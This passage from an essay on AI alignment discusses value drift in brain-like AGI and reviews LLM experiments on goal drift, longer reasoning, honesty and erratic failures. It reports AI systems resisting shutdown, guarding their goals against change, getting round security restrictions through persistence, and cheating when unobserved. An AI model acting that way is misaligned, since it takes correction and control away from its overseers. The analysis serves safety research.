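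Dai admires this arrangement but doubts it would survive a world of copied and merged minds. Another reader gave the example of voting, where "one person, one vote" seemed clear only because people couldn't copy themselves. Suppose a town of 1,000 people votes 600 to 400 against a new road. If one of the 400 had made 500 copies of herself beforehand, and each copy had a vote, the vote would have been 900 to 600 in favor.

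Medicine has already produced a case like this. For most of history, a person's breathing, heartbeat and brain activity all stopped at about the same time, so nobody had to decide which of them marked death. Ventilators then let a heart keep beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed treating such patients as dead. A 1997 Japanese law let doctors treat a brain-dead patient as dead only if the patient had agreed in writing to donate organs and the family didn't object. Ruth would have been a nurse during part of this change. She might have been quite sure that one should never take organs from the living, and still not have known whether the brain-dead patient in front of her counted as living.

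Losing one's faith is the usual human example of an ontological crisis. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* calls it a clear case, but Dai thinks it is at most a mild one. One reader objected that a believer who ranked God's displeasure above everything else would have ignored all other considerations, and after losing faith would have only those left. That would be a drastic change, but few believers live as if they ranked things that way.

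Dai also takes seriously the possibility that people's values can't be translated in any principled way, in which case nihilism might be reasonable. Another reader described being depressed for about two weeks after they stopped believing that the universe had meaning. The reader then decided that they cared about things simply because their genes and brain were set up to care, and was happier than before. This is one anonymous story, but it fits Byrnes's account, since innate drives don't depend on a belief about the universe.

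Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) complains that in most examples of ontological crises in discussions of AI, people can see how they would want the crisis to end. A mind that thought for a thousand years might face harder ones.

Byrnes thinks a mind with human social instincts would at least have a way to try to extend its values to new situations. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he imagines programmers finding the concept of "human flourishing" inside an AI and making the AI desire it. The concept is a loose bundle of associations, and some future technology might fit half of them and clash with the rest. A person would keep thinking about the technology until their instincts made them feel for or against it. An AI without those instincts might form a preference almost at random, dislike every option and do nothing, or build new concepts that it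 didn't care about.

Human instincts may not be a very good guide either. One reader remarked that an ancient Egyptian would be appalled by how badly people now worship Ra. Byrnes suspects that most common-sense ideas of goodness rest on confused concepts that "will shatter into dust" once people understand the world better, though he admits this is more a feeling than an argument.

### Over-sculpting and under-sculpting

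Programmers might hope to protect an AI's good desires by freezing them at the right moment. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to run two learning processes at once. One updates its beliefs, as when somebody tells it that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The other updates its desires, as when it tries something new, enjoys it and wants to do it again. He calls the second process sculpting, because it shapes the AI's desires to fit the reward function more and more closely.

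Over-sculpting means that the AI's desires fit the reward function too closely. Nobody knows how to write a reward function that captures exactly what people want, so desires that fit it very closely will reflect its mistakes. If human approval is part of the reward, for example, the AI might kidnap people's families to make them approve.

Under-sculpting means that the AI's desires stop updating too soon. They then depend partly on what it happened to learn first, which Byrnes considers a minor problem. He is more worried that the AI will be left with desires built on loose concepts, like "human flourishing", whose meaning shifts as it learns.

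A reader pointed out that an AI can be over-sculpted and under-sculpted at once, although the names suggest a safe amount of sculpting in between. It might have learned to flatter its trainers, which is over-sculpting, while still thinking of a person as anything with a face, which is under-sculpting.

Human brains seem to pause some of this learning selectively. In one of Byrnes's thought experiments, an all-powerful being offers him a button that will put a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and prevent 100,000 people from getting HIV. Nobody will ever know, and he presses it. The being returns each day with a worse offer. By the tenth day, the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea, and he refuses. An AI rewarded only for its visible behaviour, like the robot that cheated when nobody was looking, would learn to keep pressing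 the button.

Byrnes originally explained the difference partly by how people learn compassion. He thinks the brain updates its sense of who counts as a person only when people are physically present, so it doesn't unlearn compassion for absent people. One reader guessed that at least 1% to 5% of people would keep pressing the button anyway.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says he overstated the importance of pausing the updates. He now thinks he would refuse mainly because his reward function responds to whether he believes the aliens are happy. Pausing the updates does not by itself make anyone kind, and it can produce phobias. Someone terrified of spiders may meet thousands of harmless ones without becoming less afraid.

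### Should gut reactions keep updating?

Byrnes presents the choice as two related dilemmas. The first, the "visceral reaction updating dilemma", concerns an AI's immediate sense that something is good or bad. Suppose Nadia learns these reactions from her clients, so that advice feels good to her when it leaves them looking informed and relieved.

If her reactions keep updating, she is exposed to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once somebody optimises for it. Suppose a new drug makes people feel calm about money. Clients who take it look relieved whatever she tells them, so careless advice starts to feel as good to her as careful advice. Her developers may not notice, because the clients' satisfaction scores will be high.

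If her reactions stop updating before the drug arrives, she will go on disliking careless advice, but her beliefs will still change. She learned to feel good about letting clients decide when she couldn't predict what they would do. After the drug, she might feel equally good about all 1,000 letters to Mr Osei, because each is accurate and he is the one who signs the form. The same reaction would then no longer protect his freedom to choose.

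### Should any values be locked in?

The second is the value drift dilemma. Byrnes's example is the belief that torture is bad. If developers don't lock this belief in, they may expect the AI to keep opposing torture, but they would have no good argument that it would still do so after radical changes in technology and in its own understanding.

One drawback of locking the belief in is that the AI can't improve on it. That may seem minor in the case of torture, but people are often confident about things they have wrong. Aristotle thought that some people were slaves by nature, and he might have locked that belief in if he could.

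The other drawback is that a locked value can stop working as intended when the world changes. Suppose developers define torture as causing severe pain to someone against their will. The AI might later have to decide whether a detailed simulation of a prisoner counts as "someone", or how to treat a mind that an abuser has edited to consent. The old definition could forbid something harmless or permit something horrible, and the AI couldn't correct it without changing the value it was supposed to keep.

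Developers could lock in only the few values that nearly everyone shares. That would reduce the first drawback but not the second, because people who agree that torture is wrong may still disagree about whether that applies to simulated prisoners.

Byrnes says that when he thought about these dilemmas, he kept rejecting one plan because of one branch and then its replacement because of the other, until there seemed to be no good solution. He now leans towards the first branch of each, which means letting the AI's reactions keep updating and mostly not locking in its values.

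One of his reasons is that the human world already works this way. Another is that the AI could use its foresight to preserve the values it cares about. He would also have the AI study the dangers of AI and discuss them with people before anyone uses it to develop new technology. This would postpone some of the changes, but not those that come from the AI's own philosophical thinking.

Foresight would do less to preserve values that rest on pride, since the AI might also be proud of outgrowing them.

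### Editing one's own desires

An AI that could edit itself might settle these dilemmas without asking anyone. People already do this to a small extent by avoiding situations that would change their desires, which Byrnes calls "deliberate incomplete exploration". For example, he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to start wanting them. An AI could also change itself in ways that would be much easier than brain surgery. It could turn down the rate at which its desires update, build a successor with different code, or add a way to inspect and undo changes before they take effect.

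A mind with desires about the distant future has a reason to protect those desires from change, as with the AI that wanted only to cure cancer. Byrnes thinks AGIs will want to do this by default, but not inevitably. People, for example, often welcome changes in what they want and say they are getting older and wiser.

A reader replied that ordinary people may not pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them, but that a mind far cleverer than any human might think of it. This objection is serious here because an enlarged mind would have more foresight.

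Much depends on when the AI locks its desires. At 1,000 times human speed, it would be twelve subjective years old in less than five days. If it locked its desires then, it might keep a twelve-year-old's ideas about loyalty and fairness for the rest of its existence. Those ideas could depend on its early training, or even on the random numbers its programmers used to set it up. If it locked its desires after learning to sound honest but before learning to be honest, no later experience would correct that. Locking could also protect a decent AI from corruption, but its developers would need to know beforehand that it was decent.

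Self-editing could also remove what was keeping the AI's values steady. Another reader gave the example of someone whose quickest way to work goes through a foul-smelling passage. That person would happily wear a mask, because disliking a smell doesn't involve wanting to keep smelling it. Guilt may be similar. If an AI avoids lying only because lying feels bad, it has no reason to object to an edit that removes the bad feeling.

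A desire about the world itself is harder to remove. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023), Byrnes considers whether an AI that wanted humans to flourish would edit itself to believe falsely that they were flourishing, and he thinks it wouldn't. If a villain were about to blow up the moon, Byrnes wouldn't try to save it by convincing himself that the moon was a paper circle taped to his ceiling, because he would judge that plan by his current desire for the real moon to survive. A reader pointed out that humans fail to judge plans this way all the time.

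Sympathy Reward seems to produce both kinds of motive. Ruth wants the man begging outside the station to be all right, and she also wants to stop feeling bad about him. The first motive would give her a reason to refuse an edit that made her indifferent to him, but the second would give her a reason to accept it. A human can get relief by looking away only for a while, but an AI that can edit itself might be able to make the relief permanent.

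Byrnes mentions self-modification in a footnote to his 2026 notes. He thinks all the plans he proposes in them would survive the AI's own reflection, if they work at all, unless he is missing something. He adds that he hasn't thought about it very carefully, so this shouldn't count for much. His view is somewhat plausible, because an AI that was proud of its honesty would probably be ashamed to delete its guilt about lying. But if it thought of the guilt as an anxiety problem, it could be proud of having deleted it.

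### Judging the whole series of changes

A reader of the 2026 notes suggested that an AI should judge each change to itself by where the whole series of changes would lead. Suppose Ruth's guilt distracts her from her work, so she weakens it by 5% at a time:

After 1 edit: 95% of her guilt remains

After 50 edits: 0.95^50 ≈ 8% remains

Each edit might seem sensible, but if the original Ruth considered where the edits were heading, she could see that they would leave her with almost no guilt. She could then refuse the first one or set a limit. When Ruth approved a hundred trial copies of herself, however, each version considered only the next step.

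The reader didn't want the AI to use this reasoning to protect everything it started with. It should refuse a change that would eventually lead to torture, but not one that would only make it lose a concept it had acquired by chance. The reader thought the AI would need decent values to begin with and some willingness to defer to people's feedback.

This looks like a clear improvement on judging one edit at a time, but it requires the AI to predict what it will want after it has changed. The AI also has to judge the result using its current ideas, which are enough to recognise torture but may not be enough to judge other outcomes. Before her enlargement, Nadia could have ruled out a future in which she lied to Mr Osei, but she couldn't have said which of the 1,000 letters she ought to send him, because she had never had to choose between them.

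### The same dilemmas without AI

Byrnes says both dilemmas would exist even if AGI were impossible. People have faced the second when writing constitutions. Germany's forbids any amendment that would remove its protection of human dignity, but judges still have to decide what dignity requires. In 2006, the Constitutional Court ruled that the air force could not shoot down a hijacked plane with innocent passengers on board. Lawmakers can fix the wording and leave later generations to interpret it, but this doesn't make the interpretations predictable.

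New concepts would be a problem for humans too. *Ontological cluelessness* describes the possibility that people have not yet found the right basic categories for understanding the universe. If they haven't, better categories could unsettle human values whether a person or a machine discovered them.

Carlsmith discusses Robin Hanson's complaint that people concerned about AI risk want too much control over the values that will steer the future. Carlsmith finds parts of the complaint implausible but thinks it points to a real discomfort. No generation has been able to choose its great-grandchildren's values, so it would be odd to require that an AI's values never change.

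AI does make some of this worse. Doctors, courts and religious groups have argued about brain death for more than fifty years and still don't all agree, but nobody could end the argument by editing everyone's sense of when a person has died. An enlarged AI could reach its own answer to a question like that in an afternoon, then modify itself so that it never changed its mind.

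## What language models do with more time and context

Developers already give language models more time to think and longer contexts, and researchers have measured how the models' behaviour changes. Language models aren't brain-like AGI, so the results don't carry over directly. But nobody can yet test how a brain-like AI would change with far more time to think, and language models are the only artificial minds on which anyone has tried something similar.

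### Fixed weights and long transcripts

A language model learns largely by imitating text that people wrote. People have Approval Reward, so Byrnes isn't surprised that the models act as if they had it too, "at least to some extent" (*6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*). Many people find this hopeful, but pessimists answer that the behaviour is fake, brittle or unstable, and that it will break down as the models become more powerful. Byrnes doesn't take a side, partly because he doesn't expect language models to become AGI. Experiments can test for brittleness by changing a model's circumstances, but they can't easily show whether anything like a social drive causes its good behaviour.

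A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, usually stay fixed while it works. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists this as a limit of extra thinking time, because by default the thinking leaves nothing in the model for later use. The next run starts from the same place unless somebody has saved notes, much like the weekly copies of Ruth. A brain-like AI would keep learning as it worked, so a bad day's work could change its goals.

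The context window is the text a model can draw on at once, including its instructions, the conversation and its own earlier reasoning. Developers measure it in tokens, which are pieces of text slightly shorter than a word on average. A window of 100,000 tokens holds about as much as a novel. The window is more like a pile of papers on a desk than like human working memory, which holds about four items. The model can reach everything in the window but may never connect two passages that are far apart.

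*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model can lose track of an intention. In "commitment drift", the intention is missing from the later text. In "binding drift", the intention and the thing it concerns are both present, but the model no longer connects them. For example, a model mediating between 400 households could have all their letters and an instruction to protect the sick in its context window, but fail to connect the instruction with the letter that mentions dialysis.

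### Emails to a fund manager

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each model either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions, and it couldn't do both. The model then received emails and news stories that contained arguments for the other goal but no orders to switch. A drift score of 0 meant that the model invested at least as faithfully as it did without pressure, and 1 was the worst possible score.

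Over 30 simulated quarters, models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 with a brief instruction to maximise profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 with a brief instruction to minimise emissions. When models were also told that this was their only goal and that they should ignore the other, the drift almost disappeared.

The models had more trouble changing course. In another version, they had to pursue profit for a while as a means to an end, then go back to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, but it sometimes kept stocks it should have sold.

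Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless text of the same length, most of the drift went away, so distance from the instruction can't have been the main cause. When they replaced the model's earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. The models seem to have been copying the pattern of what came before. Most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call the explanation suggestive.

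Newer models drift much less on their own, but they can still continue drift that another model began. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulation with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and found almost no drift over 30 steps. They then gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and had it continue for ten more steps. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini kept drifting. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

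This counts against the hope that, if short-lived copies of Ruth did a thousand years of work, a fresh copy would be shocked by notes that had come to recommend lying. Some fresh models continued from where a worse one had left off. GPT-5.1's behavior shows that this isn't inevitable, but developers would have to test for it.

### Forgetting an aim or changing it

A model that buys the wrong stocks may have adopted a new goal or lost track of the old one. Arike and colleagues asked the models at the end of each run what their goal was. After the hardest version of the test, GPT-4o mini, whose investments had also shifted, usually named a goal that conflicted with its instructions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. In the later experiments, several models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones, which looks more like poor follow-through than a change of goal.

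OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training this one to remember them kept it aligned for longer. This suggests that forgetting was at least part of the problem. Developers can also cause forgetting by accident, because software often compresses earlier text when a run outgrows the model's context window. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, warns that this compression can silently erase material. An agent could then break a rule it would otherwise have followed, because the rule is no longer in its context.

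Drift can be an improvement. Arike and colleagues noticed that their emails worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, qualities that developers train into models. Menon and colleagues also ran a simulated emergency room where they instructed the model to put insured patients first, and they counted it as drifting if it moved sicker patients up the queue. Ruth would also have moved sicker patients up, and her neighbours would think better of her for it.

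A low drift score therefore shows that a model is obedient, which doesn't mean it is decent. Arike and colleagues also tested only goals given in written instructions. They left goals learned in training for later research, though those would more closely match the values of a brain-like AI.

If a brain-like AI lost track of things on long tasks, it would first fail to follow orders and keep promises. Its kindness might hold up better, since Ruth doesn't need a reminder to feel sorry for a man who is begging. It would be more worrying if the AI copied its own past conduct. A language model's lapse stops influencing it once the transcript is gone, but in a mind that keeps learning, a lapse that happened to bring a reward could become a habit and eventually a desire.

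### Thinking for longer before answering

Other experiments give a model more time to reason before it replies, rather than a long task. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found several cases where this made the results worse. In one test, they told models that someone had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant mathematics, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little or no reasoning, but was right only about 85% to 90% of the time when it reasoned at length. When the same model had to predict students' grades without examples, more reasoning led it to rely less on hours of study, which was the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress, which were plausible but weaker predictors.

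The researchers also asked models multiple-choice questions about being switched off. Claude Sonnet 4's answers became less accepting of shutdown as its reasoning got longer, while those of OpenAI's o3 became slightly more accepting and DeepSeek R1's hardly changed. The questions were about feelings, so a reluctant answer is very different from an attempt to prevent a shutdown, and Sonnet 4 often added that its preference might only be simulated. Most of the researchers' other safety tests gave flat or noisy results.

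Reasoning had a better effect on honesty. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas such as whether to accept praise for a colleague's work when admitting the truth would mean losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. Without reasoning, the models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time. They were more likely to choose it if they reasoned first and, in general, the longer they reasoned, up to 64 sentences. The researchers say that people, by contrast, tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate, but the human experiments that Köbis and colleagues combined had more mixed results.

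The models' honesty doesn't seem to come from the arguments in their reasoning. Yuan and colleagues removed the final decision from some of the reasoning and had another model guess it. The guesses were about 97% accurate when the decision was honest but only 53%, about chance, when it was deceptive. Rewording the question, running the model again or adding random noise to the model's internal activity was also much more likely to turn a deceptive answer honest than the reverse. The researchers think honesty is the more stable state and that any long train of thought tends to end up there.

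If they are right, these models have something like the pull that kept a mind near its starting point in the second model of value drift. But 64 sentences are very little evidence about what would happen over a thousand years. The models were also mostly recommending honesty to someone else, who would lose the raise.

Reasoning has mixed effects on how well language models follow rules. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) used translation prompts that supply a meaning for a word, some of which tell the model to ignore that meaning. Reasoning made GPT-5.5 much better at ignoring it, but two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on used the supplied meaning almost every time. In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025), models had to share a secret only with users who met certain conditions. Reasoning helped slightly with users who were entitled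 to the secret, but made one small model, Qwen-3 8B, leak considerably more. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trained Qwen-3 8B to handle conflicting instructions from different sources, and found no further benefit from forcing it to think longer about them.

| Behaviour | Model | Little or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts being switched off | Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 47% |
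| Accepts being switched off | o3 | 72% | 76% |
| Ignores the supplied meaning when told to | GPT-5.5 | 68% | 97% |
| Responds correctly to users entitled to the secret | Qwen-3 14B | 89% | 92% |

So whether more thought makes a language model behave better depends on the model and the test. These experiments also can't show whether such changes would accumulate. If Sonnet 4 reasons its way to disliking shutdown on Monday, it has to do so again on Tuesday, whereas Ruth would start Tuesday with Monday's conclusion. Developers could learn more by letting a model keep its conclusions from one day to the next and checking whether its answers moved further each time or levelled off.

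### Consistent failures and scattered ones

Suppose Nadia gives bad pension advice in 30 separate runs. If she recommends the same overpriced fund every time, she may be pursuing something other than her client's interest. If she recommends a different bad fund each time, she is probably just confused. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this difference by splitting a model's error into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the part that changes from run to run:

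error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples of each. When models reasoned for longer or took more actions, variance made up a larger share of their errors. Hard questions take longer, which could explain this, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts still varied considerably more, but were about equally accurate.

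But when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be partly a symptom of incoherence, since a model that has lost track of the problem keeps going.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the result is more likely to look like an industrial accident than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that their measure can't support this, because it is only a ratio. Some invented numbers show the problem:

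| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 50% |
| Long reasoning, more scattered | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 75% |
| Long reasoning, less biased | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 83% |

Error-incoherence rises in both of the long cases. In one, the model's answers are more scattered, but it is exactly as biased towards the wrong answer as before. In the other, the model has become better at the task. A very capable model that makes a few random errors could score close to 100% on error-incoherence and still be dangerous.

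One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for alignment, especially for superintelligence. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that something unrelated to the models could also explain the experimental results. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. A narrower result survives, which is that errors vary more from run to run when models reason for longer without being made to.

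Models also fail erratically in much longer runs. *The Horizon Gap* describes Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has a "meltdown" in some runs and rarely recovers. These meltdowns aren't clearly connected to the context window filling up, so a bigger window might not prevent them.

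Hägele and colleagues point out that variance usually accumulates unless something corrects it, as it does in a random walk. A language model's errors accumulate in the transcript, while a brain-like AI's could accumulate in its beliefs and desires unless its innate drives corrected them. Averaging would help with some decisions. If ten copies of Nadia each gave an estimate, the average would have about a tenth of the variance of a single estimate, as long as their mistakes were independent. But averaging wouldn't remove a bias they all shared, and it can't undo an action Nadia has already taken, such as sending a payment to the wrong account.

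### More attempts at the same task

A mind can also do more harm over a longer run without forgetting anything or wanting anything new, because even a small, constant rate of breaches gives more breaches over time. In a related case, OpenAI reports that persistence sometimes led its long-running model to find ways around security restrictions to finish a task, whereas earlier models had usually stopped and gone back to the user.

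Suppose each attempt to get past a restriction has a 2% chance of working. A model that gives up after three attempts will get through about 6% of the time, while one that makes up to 200 attempts will get through about 98% of the time. The two models may be equally motivated to finish the task. People who had watched only the first model might mistake its giving up for respect for the restriction.

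OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures and added a monitor that looks at a whole sequence of actions, since each step can look acceptable on its own. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited internal access and saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published its account in July 2026. This is a company's report on its own product over a short period, but it shows that testing the model on short tasks had not been enough.

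A longer attention span would give a brain-like AI this kind of persistence by design. Ruth might leave a locked medicine cupboard alone partly because she has other patients to see. If she could work on the problem for a subjective month, only her respect for the lock could hold her back. If she did open it, for a good reason, she would learn from her success, unlike a language model with fixed weights, which keeps no trace of a success after the run ends. She might feel pleased with herself and try the next lock sooner.
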